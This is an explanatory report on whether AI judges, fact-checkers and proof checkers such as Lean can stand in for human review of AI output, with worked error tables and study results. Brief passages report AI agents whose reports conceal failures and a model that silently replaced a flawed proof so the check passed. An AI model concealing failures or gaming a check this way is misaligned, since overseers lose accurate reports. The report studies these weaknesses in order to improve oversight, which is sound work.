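# When an AI check of AI output can stand in for human review

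## What an AI check must do to count as oversight

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write reports, code and summaries faster than people can read them, and other AI systems now review much of that work. An AI check is any step in which a model or program, rather than a person, judges whether an AI system's output is good enough to use. Some organisations add such a check to human review. Others practise substitution, which means replacing a human review with an AI check.

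In an invented but ordinary case, a purchasing manager asks an AI model whether a supplier can meet a large contract. The model writes a twelve-page report that gives the supplier's revenue, cites a safety audit and recommends signing. Having no time to look up the sources, the manager pastes the report into a second AI model and asks whether it is accurate. The second model replies that the report is accurate and well supported, and the manager signs the contract.

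That approval establishes very little so far. The second model had only the text of the report and what it retained from training. It could detect that two revenue figures disagree, or that a percentage does not follow from its parts, but it could not open the supplier's accounts or find out whether the audit exists. Its approval is evidence of accuracy only if the same model, asked in the same way, approves accurate reports more often than inaccurate ones, and the manager does not know whether it does.

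Some managers use one AI to fact-check another even though they know that AI makes mistakes, according to a commercial survey of UK business leaders by the market-research company GWI (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). Of the leaders surveyed, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision on an AI-generated insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. Just under four in ten reported internal rework as a result, 36% reported delayed decisions, and 35% reported customer complaints. (The article also reports financial losses for "more than half (26%)", which is contradictory.) The survey shows that people whom AI errors have already hurt still check one AI with another, but none of these percentages measures how many do.

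Organisations usually turn to AI checks because there is too much AI output for people to review. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous systems, cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. Barry (2025), in *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, described organisations that used AI models to check other models because their staff could not keep up.

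### Counting what a check catches

The generator is the system that produces an output, and the checker is the model, program or person that judges it. Researchers also call the checker a verifier, judge, reviewer or monitor. Suppose the generator in the purchasing case writes 100 reports, the checker passes or flags each one, and someone later works out which reports were right.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
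|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the other 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. If the company uses everything that passes, it also uses the five wrong outputs that the checker missed, which are called escaped errors.

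This check improves the ratio of correct to wrong reports from 4 to 1 before checking to 14.4 to 1 among the reports that pass. That is an improvement by a factor of 3.6, which is the pass rate for correct outputs (90%) divided by the miss rate (25%). A checker that approves everything has a factor of 1, so its approval carries no information. It would still give the right verdict on 80 of these 100 reports, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to a checker's value.

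Published figures allow a rough calculation of the same kind. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), language models marked free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model of the same family. When the smaller model answered the questions as multiple choice, it got 41% right. If it did no better without options, then at least 30 of every 100 answers were wrong but passed, and the judge missed at least half of the errors. Both models are old and the figure is no guide to current judges, but it shows how much a pass rate can overstate accuracy.

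In a survey reported in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or an external audience.

### Four ways to arrange a check

In self-critique, the same model writes a draft, is told to look for faults in it, and often revises it. The critique may happen in the same conversation or in a fresh context, a new session in which the checker does not see the conversation that produced the output. Self-critique costs little to run and can catch a skipped instruction or a miscopied number. But if the model learned something false about the supplier in training, that error is present both when it writes the draft and when it checks it.

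A separate AI evaluator, like the one the purchasing manager used, is a second model that grades, ranks or approves the first model's output. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model), and several public leaderboards use it to score models. The evaluator may return a yes or no, a mark, or written objections. The judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment could use only their internal knowledge, but an organisation can also give its evaluator source documents and search tools. A second model may not be independent of the first, because the two can have shared errors, meaning that they get the same items wrong more often than their separate error rates would predict.

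An automated fact-checking program splits the output into statements, searches documents or the web for passages relevant to each, and labels each statement as supported, contradicted or not found. For the supplier report, it could compare the revenue figure with the filed accounts and search for the audit, but it would have nothing to check the recommendation to sign against. A model usually splits and labels the statements, so the method makes errors of its own, but the evidence comes from a source other than the generator.

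In the remaining arrangement, AI-assisted review, a person makes the decision after seeing an AI's answer, criticism or argument. Much of the research on scalable oversight (methods intended to let people supervise AI work that they cannot fully check unaided) concerns this arrangement. The AI's help can mislead the person. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people verified the work of an AI agent that operates a computer, while they could see a trace of its steps. Attention to the steps gave people useful context, but it could also justify relying on the agent too much. Someone therefore has to measure the accuracy of a person working with an AI assistant, as with any other checker.

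### Two senses of oversight

Goel and colleagues use the term "AI oversight" when models evaluate and supervise other models, whether by scoring outputs or by labeling training data. In this sense, oversight means finding errors, which a machine can do well or badly.

In law and policy, "oversight" means more than finding errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Monitoring and validating are ways to find errors, but intervening and overriding require the authority to stop the output, and someone must answer for how that authority is used.

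The clearest legal example is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 covers high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what the people who oversee these systems must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that deploys the system to assign this job to trained staff with sufficient authority. On the paper's reading, the Act requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present. Draft guidelines from the European Commission support this reading, because they keep a system in the high-risk class if the person overseeing it cannot in fact overturn its output.

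Either sense can apply without the other. A checker that catches 95% of errors still stops none of them if its objections go to a log that nobody opens. A director who never reads the reports finds no errors, even with the authority to cancel any contract.

Software can do part of the stopping. A company can adopt a rule that a failed check blocks publication, and the rule will work when no one is on duty. But someone chose the rule, and someone can withdraw it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues more generally that when people delegate the application of a standard, its authority still traces back to people or institutions, and their judgment can move from the moment of use to the moment of design or into an institutional procedure. If that is right, an AI check can replace human review and still count as oversight in the larger sense, provided that a person with the power to do so has decided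 which checker may approve which outputs and stands behind that decision. How much that person can fairly answer for is disputed, but an organisation cannot settle the question of authority by pointing to a good catch rate.

### Five working questions

The questions below are for anyone who has to decide whether an AI check may stand in for a human reviewer. They are this report's own, and no statute or standard sets them out in this form.

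1. What exactly is claimed? "The report is accurate" may mean that the figures match the accounts, that the audit exists, or that signing is wise. A comparison with documents can settle the figures and the audit. Whether to sign also depends on how much risk the company wants to bear. The purchasing manager asked about all of this at once and received a single yes.

2. What evidence does the checker have that the generator did not supply? In the purchasing case it had none beyond its training. *The Ineliminable Anchor* makes the success of verification depend on reference information, and filed accounts, a database or a test that runs the code would all qualify. A citation in the report qualifies only if the checker opens the cited document. The danger is greater with agents, which carry out many steps on their own: as Mitchell and colleagues note, an agent's report can conceal its failures,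 and a checker that reads nothing else has no means of discovering them.

3. How often does it catch this generator's real errors? A catch rate belongs to a particular checker, generator and kind of task. A checker may do well on planted errors, which testers put into an output on purpose, and badly on the mistakes that the generator makes by itself. A vendor's figure for some other model's output has the same defect.

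4. What happens when it objects? Escalation means sending an output to a person because the AI check failed, disagreed or was unsure. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes escalation pathways that specify the triggers, the named parties and the response times. Without these an objection may have no effect; the purchasing manager, faced with a no, could have asked again until the answer was yes. False alarms matter here too. Keep the rates from the table but let the generator improve until only 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. The checker now raises 113 objections, of which 98 are baseless, and the person who receives them has every reason to stop reading.

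5. Who answers for the result, and where is that recorded? The contract bears the manager's signature. Nothing on file shows that a second model approved the report, which model it was, what it had in front of it, or that no person looked at the accounts.

### The comparison with human review

The fair comparison for the second model is human review as organisations practise it, which also misses errors. An expert with access to the accounts and an afternoon to review them would very probably have done better, but the manager was never going to hire one.

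Academic peer reviewers are specialists, but they can miss made-up references. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up, according to figures cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). A program can look up whether a cited work exists, so an automated check could plausibly catch this kind of error better than human reviewers do. The same paper cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI, so an organisation that believes it has human review may already have an AI check that nobody chose or tested.

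Ordinary office review is often even less thorough. Brightmine's *AI mistrust costing businesses £29bn* reports a survey by the technology company UnlikelyAI in which staff spent two and a half hours a week verifying or redoing AI results. Checking meant quick sense checks for 18% of respondents, while 20% redid some or all of a task by hand. *LAAF* separates substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning, from ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off. It warns that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests for permission.

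People may also hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold humans. An interviewee in Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) complained that if AI were wrong 1% of the time and a person 10%, all the attention would go to the AI's errors. His percentages are illustrations, not measurements, but the complaint is reasonable. A company that rejects an AI checker for missing a quarter of errors but keeps a human reviewer who misses half will let more errors through.

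Weak human review alone does not justify replacing it with an AI check. Mitchell and colleagues also start from the weakness of human review, but conclude that developers and employers should give overseers better tools, rotate them and keep their skills in use. A poor reviewer may still be better than the available AI check, or may catch different errors. To find out, an organisation has to fill in the table for both the AI check and its own reviewers, using the same outputs and with the reviewers working at their usual pace.

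## Checking facts against sources

The purchasing manager's second model never opened the supplier's accounts. An automated fact-checking program would at least have looked for them. Researchers had worked out the basic method before 2025, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). FActScore, from 2023, split a generated text into single facts and measured the share that a trusted source supported. SAFE, from 2024, used a language model to split the text and searched the web for evidence. Most later systems also split the text, retrieve evidence, judge each claim and combine the verdicts.

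### One paragraph, four claims

Suppose the supplier report contains this invented passage: "Harlow Castings, which had revenue of £48 million in 2025, runs two foundries. An outside auditor passed both of them in March 2026, and late deliveries fell to 2%." The revenue and the number of foundries are correct. But the auditor passed only one foundry, and 2% is the share of goods that customers sent back. A sound check would accept the first two claims and flag the other two. The table shows what happens if one error enters at each of the first three steps.

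| Claim | What the program does | Its verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was £48 million | Retrieval error: the search returns the parent company's accounts, which show £61 million | Contradicted | Supported |
| Harlow runs two foundries | No error | Supported | Supported |
| An auditor passed both foundries | Splitting error: the rewritten claim says "the foundry", and a certificate for one foundry supports that | Supported | Contradicted |
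| Late deliveries fell to 2% | Judging error: the annual review mentions late deliveries and a 2% return rate in one sentence, and the model merges them | Supported | Not supported |

The last step adds another error. Three of the four claims were marked as supported, so a program that scores the passage by its share of supported claims gives it 75%. If the company accepts anything above 70%, the passage goes to the manager with both false claims in it, and the only claim the program rejected is true.

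Splitting errors are fairly common but often harmless. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims a model drew from them. Eleven had problems, such as a slight shift in meaning or a pronoun that referred to nothing, and correcting them barely changed the scores. Failing to split a compound statement is more dangerous. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that evidence for one part can get the whole statement passed.

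Studies disagree on whether splitting claims improves accuracy, according to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026). The type of text probably explains part of the disagreement. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a commercial system, sold by their own company, that has several models check the parts of each claim. On multi-sentence summaries of news articles, the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models caught 21 when it read each summary whole. Many of the extra catches were single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries. The same strictness hurt on claims from Wikipedia, where the system passed 71% of the supported claims and the single model passed 88%, partly because the system rejected fair paraphrases.

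Retrieval errors can do much more damage, and poor evidence can be worse than no evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 real-world claims three times with the same prompt. It labelled 51 correctly with no evidence, 55 with evidence that human annotators had selected, and only 24 with passages from a simple keyword search. Letting the model ask for a second search raised the last figure to 30. The keyword method was crude, and the damage was much smaller on 55 climate claims from social media, where the model got 60% right with retrieved passages and 69% with none. Later steps cannot fully repair poor retrieval, because a judging step can reject a bad combination of passages but cannot supply a passage that an earlier step never selected (*The Warrant Gap*, 2026).

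### Three questions about a citation

If the report cites the auditor's certificate, a reader can ask whether the certificate exists, whether it states that both foundries passed, and whether both foundries are safe. Many tools that advertise "citation checking" check only one of these.

Software can check whether a source exists, which would have exposed the AI-invented cases that courts have fined lawyers for citing. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five such tools on documents with invented references. The tools gave useful warnings, but they also misread references, ran into incomplete records and searched databases that lacked genuine works. According to *CiteAudit* (2026), existing systems often cannot catch invented references without also rejecting real ones. A failed search therefore proves little, though a match is good evidence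 that a work exists. For *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), people searched for each suspect reference by its link, page numbers or title, and called it invented only if they found no such work or if the nearest match differed in at least two main details.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires opening the source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated this check for reports with citations written by 14 models. For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers allowed longer research by raising the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the links still worked, but support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus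 4.6.

Those support figures may be too low. The judge was a language model calibrated on only 50 to 100 manual reviews, and it counted "uncertain" as a failure. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the writer may not have meant it to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that measured citation accuracy at between 78% and 94%. The measured rate depends heavily on the method, but the gap between how often links work and how often the linked pages support the claims is too large for scoring rules alone to explain.

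A claim can match its cited source and still be false. The source may be out of date, disputed or cherry-picked, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact*. Citation checks also skip any sentence without a citation. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) tries to close this gap with an agent that picks out factual statements and searches for evidence on each.

### Where the checker gets its evidence

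A checker can answer from memory, read the sources that the generator cited, or search for others. If it answers from memory, it can check facts no better than the manager's second model could. If it reads only the cited sources, it can find a misquotation but not an unfavourable audit that the generator left out.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much searching helps, using two sets of long answers. People labelled the claims in the second set. The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each method missed.

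| Method | Miss rate, first set | Miss rate, second set | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 69% | 42% | 0 |
| FActScore | 57% | 47% | 36 |
| SAFE | 64% | 66% | 107 |
| VeriFastScore | 38% | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 42% | 36% | 3 |

EAVer, the researchers' own system, runs on a model with only 8 billion parameters, yet it missed fewer errors than Claude did from memory. It groups related claims and reuses evidence, so it needs few searches. But searching does not guarantee better results. SAFE ran more than a hundred searches per text and still did worse on the second set than Claude did from memory.

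A model given the right document may still answer from memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking a model for a verdict and the sentences behind it, then deleting those sentences and asking again. A model that relies on the evidence should now answer "not enough information". On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth, which means it went on giving many of the same verdicts. Some of this is legitimate, since other sentences in an article may support the same claim, and the models tested were small and old. The researchers also trained a small Llama model on examples with the evidence removed, where the right answer was to abstain. Its initial accuracy rose from 83% to 96%, and it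 kept less than 1% of that accuracy after the first deletion. Ordinary training on claims with their evidence produced equally good initial accuracy, but that model kept about 89% of it after the first deletion, so an accuracy score cannot show whether a checker relies on its sources.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A search can find a report's number in the source even when the report has attached that number to the wrong thing. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in scientific papers written by AI research agents. They used a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. The benchmark preserves the agents' result files, so a reader can check which experiment produced each number.

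Their checker is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper. It then compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words that identify the entry (E), such as a column heading or file name:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels, which share words with almost any text. The best entry must score at least 0.12. The program then runs the same search for ten decoys, false values very close to the real one (for 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593). It certifies the number only if the real value outscores every decoy.

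One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, which the program certified after finding 0.87487 in a result file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper gave 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

The researchers fixed these thresholds before anyone labelled a claim. Human annotators then classified 256 numbers from 18 papers. They saw the text and the three closest entries but never the program's verdict. For a final test on eight new papers, a second annotator independently labelled 48 of the 72 numbers. The two annotators agreed on 94% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. Both annotators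 co-wrote the paper, so the labels were blinded but did not come from outside the research team.

Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result but could not do so for 53. Only six of those 53 were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. When the sample was reweighted to represent all the papers' claims, this kind of error made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. In one case, the only source for an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. A program that checks only whether the number appears somewhere accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

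The full program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. The other 7 were among the 53 unsupported numbers, a miss rate of 13%. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, passed 19 of the 53, or 36%. But Claude also recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, while the program certified only half of them, or about a third after reweighting. The program is therefore useful for confirming that a number is traceable, but a missing certificate is nearly useless as evidence that a number is unsupported. A certificate shows only that a recorded result supports the number, not that the experiment was sound. These rates come from a single benchmark of scientific papers and may differ for business reports.

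### How accurate the checkers are now

Current AI checkers miss many errors even when given the right document. The benchmark LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label. Its standard score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the percentage of supported claims a checker accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims it rejects. The best published systems score about 79.5%, according to Hobbs and Hinson, whose own system ties with them.

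Checkers with similar scores on that average can differ widely in how many unsupported claims they let through. On a sample of these claims, one of the models in Hobbs and Hinson's system passed 90% of supported claims and caught 68% of unsupported ones. Another passed 80% and caught 80%. Their balanced accuracies are one point apart, but the first lets through about a third of unsupported claims, while the second lets through a fifth.

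Long research reports are harder to check, because the evidence for one sentence may be spread across several papers. When Huang and colleagues tested checkers on such reports, SAFE was right on 56% of claims. SAFE reads search snippets, and such programs tend to label a claim unsupported when a search fails. It recognised only 41% of the supported claims. The researchers' own agent, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions of each, was right on 83% of claims, and on 87% when it ran on GPT-5. The agent cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76%. These results may overstate the agent's accuracy, since experts settled the benchmark's labels partly by reviewing its verdicts. But PhD-level specialists working alone got only 61% right on a hidden set of test claims in their own fields, most of which contained planted errors,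 so an unaided expert is a weak standard for judging a machine on this task.

### When the evidence is missing

A checker needs three verdicts. "Verified" means it found evidence for the claim, and "rejected" means it found evidence against it. "Unresolved" covers everything else: the search found nothing, the source would not open, or the sources conflict. Missing evidence must lead to "unresolved", never to "verified". *Nomad* (2026) applies a version of this rule to research reports, marking a claim with no citation as "uncited" and one whose sources it cannot retrieve as "unverifiable". Missing evidence should not lead to "rejected" either. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' final test, 57% of the numbers the program could not certify were in fact traceable.

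Letting a model decide whether there is enough evidence to judge a claim is risky. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests on real-world claims, no system scored above 0.27 out of 1 at identifying claims with too little evidence (the score, F1, combines false alarms and misses). For conflicting evidence, the best score was 0.22. Ordinary code can mark a claim unresolved whenever a search returns nothing, before any model sees it. Irrelevant search results are harder to handle. An organisation can test its checker for this by deleting the relevant passages, as Deng and colleagues did, and counting how often the verdict stays the same.

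The rule still leaves people with a lot of checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program certified 23% of the numbers in their final test, after reweighting. At that rate, a person would have to check 77 of the numbers in a report that has 100. If each check took five minutes, the work would take more than six hours, and over half of that time would be spent on numbers that turn out to be fine. Difficult claims take longer. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours of expert work to label 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

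A model can save the reviewer time by showing the most likely source for each number. It should not decide on its own which numbers are traceable, because when Claude judged an uncertified number traceable, it was wrong one time in five. A company without enough time to review every claim can delete the unresolved ones or publish them labeled as unconfirmed.

### Which checks can run without a person

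A successful exact comparison needs no human confirmation, provided that someone has specified the right record to compare against. Software can establish that a reference matches a catalogue record, that a quotation appears word for word in the cited document, that a date falls within a period, or that a figure equals a named field in a particular set of accounts. If a comparison fails, the reason may only be that the program misread the text or that the database has a gap, so the item goes to a person as unresolved.

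A model can judge on its own whether a passage supports a paraphrase, but only in the clearest cases. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two models agreed with high confidence that a claim was supported in 20% of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those. A company might reasonably let such claims through if it found a similar rate on its own documents and could tolerate about 13 errors in 1,000. The other 80% would need a further check, and even the best available checkers pass about one in five unsupported claims.

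People still have to deal with sources that conflict or that may be dishonest or out of date, and with facts that no accessible document records. For Harlow Castings, a program can find the filed accounts by company number, match the revenue, and confirm that the auditor's register lists one certificate, but a person has to phone and ask about the second foundry.

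## Checking with tests and proof checkers

Tests and proof checkers use fixed rules to check code and mathematics, much as an exact comparison with the filed accounts checks a revenue figure. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from axioms or earlier results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use the proof checker Lean.

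A model's review of a proof is an opinion that depends on the model's training and may change if someone asks again. Whether Lean accepts a proof depends only on the file and the rules, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that when a small trusted program checks an untrusted model's proof, the model's mistakes can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. Mathematicians can therefore split a problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine the results, confident that each piece is correct, as Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*.

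In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to a mathematician's blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Three retractions are too few to prove much, since over half the papers had no Lean code, but proof checkers catch this kind of error.

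### What still has to be trusted

A pass can still mislead if the checking software has a bug, if the formal statement differs from what its author meant, or if the tests leave out the case that matters.

Software bugs are probably the rarest of these problems, but they do occur. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the famous Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks each step. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a bug report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's online post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that until then, a malicious program could have got any theorem past the kernel. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof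 could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three more such flaws, which testers had found with AI. Running two checkers is still sensible, since a false proof then has to get past both.

Someone also has to run the checker. Anthropic's translation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean had 13 million lines. The Xena blogger's computer ran out of memory trying to check it, and the blogger declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

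### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will therefore reject any attempt to prove the statement but accept a very short proof that it is false. A model told to settle the statement could return a valid, machine-checked "disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem", when the only mistake is that the formal statement leaves out the word "positive".

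Most mathematicians would spot that mistake at once because they know the theorem is true. They don't have that knowledge when a result is new, and its statement can be very long. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the trickiest definitions. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because an error in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

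Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counted 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI translations into Lean, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

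Even when the statement checked in Lean matches the written one, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a false proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. If acceptance by Lean is the only measure of success, a model can keep revising until something passes, and it succeeds even if it has replaced a bad argument.

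Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. The theorem is proved either way, and they do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. But anyone who wants to reuse the lemma as printed cannot rely on the Lean check.

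Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. So no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text, but a competent reader can still resolve the ambiguities in many particular texts.

### The fidelity audit

Eigner and colleagues extend this argument beyond mathematics. They separate the author's claim from the artefact, which is the formal theorem, script or simulation that the computer runs. The tool checks only the artefact. If an AI writes a statistical script that drops a group of patients the paper includes, the software may do the calculation correctly but on the wrong set of patients.

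Their remedy is a fidelity audit, which asks whether each artefact checks the claim as its author stated it. The auditor may be an AI, and it sees only the claim, the source and the final artefacts, so that the reasoning of whoever built them does not influence it. It works in nine steps:

1. Take the list of claims, fixed before any tool ran.
2. Extract the claims again from the source.
3. Record which artefact checks each claim, and how.
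4. Look for empty passes, such as a Lean proof with a placeholder where a step should be.
5. Translate each artefact literally back into words, for example "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only".
6. Change one condition or data item at a time and run the check again. If it still passes where the change should matter, the check never used that item.
7. Compare the record from step 3 with the one made when the tools ran.
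8. Log every mismatch and its severity.
9. Propose a verdict for each claim.

The verdict is "faithful" if the auditor finds no difference, "proof-changed" if the claim holds by a different argument, as with the cubic expression above, and "statement-changed" if the artefact answers a different question, as the Fermat "disproof" does. An ambiguous claim may be "undecided", and a claim is "not proven" if a faithful attempt to check it failed. A person decides what to do about each mismatch, and a critical mismatch halts the audit until they decide. The wider framework also records which decisions people made and which the AI made.

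A small trial of the tools shows why a person has to be involved. One claim was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB could not settle either. The three runs took about a minute and a half in total, but only the author of the claim could say which reading was intended.

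This trial covered two claims and stopped before the audit, so it does not show how many mismatches an audit would catch or how much work it would take. The same AI model wrote the formal versions for all three tools and translated them back into words, so it could have made the same misreading each time. Eigner and colleagues therefore hold that agreement between AI systems is never evidence that an artefact matches its claim. That seems too strict, because agreement between models that misread different claims would be some evidence, but they are right that agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence.

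### What reviewers found in ten AI proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, on subjects from coding theory to quantum information. OpenAI says an internal model produced the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the work, at least one for each of the ten chapters.

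The main result of every chapter had a proof in Lean, and the project's records listed no placeholders in those proofs. The Lean proofs did not cover every claim in the book, and they could not establish that the formal statements meant the same as the printed theorems, that the written arguments were sound, or that the results were new. Reviewers examined these questions in very different depth. Some recalculated constants or went through lemmas, while others looked at the proof's structure, its citations or its match with the Lean version. One reviewer of the first chapter independently calculated its central constant but did not rederive every estimate behind it.

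No confirmed error remained in a principal result. The weakest point was Chapter 8, on a conjecture about volumes. Neither reviewer found a mistake there, but one asked for minor changes and the other for a major revision because several steps were too compressed to check. If the formal statement matches the printed one, the Lean proof already establishes the theorem, but it is still uncertain whether the written proof is correct.

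In Chapter 6, the reviewers mistakenly reported in an early audit that a condition in the proof was the wrong way round. The printed formula had a bar over one symbol, which made it the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the symbol became the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Human objections to an AI's work therefore also need to be checked against the original.

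The favourable result deserves some caution because Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project and had also worked on the Chapter 6 audit. Also, three chapters had only one assessment each, and the project counts AI-written analysis as human review if a person has checked and adopted it. Later mathematics separately supports some chapters. For example, Song proved a stronger version of Chapter 7's result on how hard certain problems are to approximate. If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's.

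### What the Yang–Mills committee added

In October 2026 OpenAI presented a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, has a rigorous mathematical construction. David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) led a group to interpret the result, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. A committee of five then compared the Lean code's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal treatment (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 3 November 2026).

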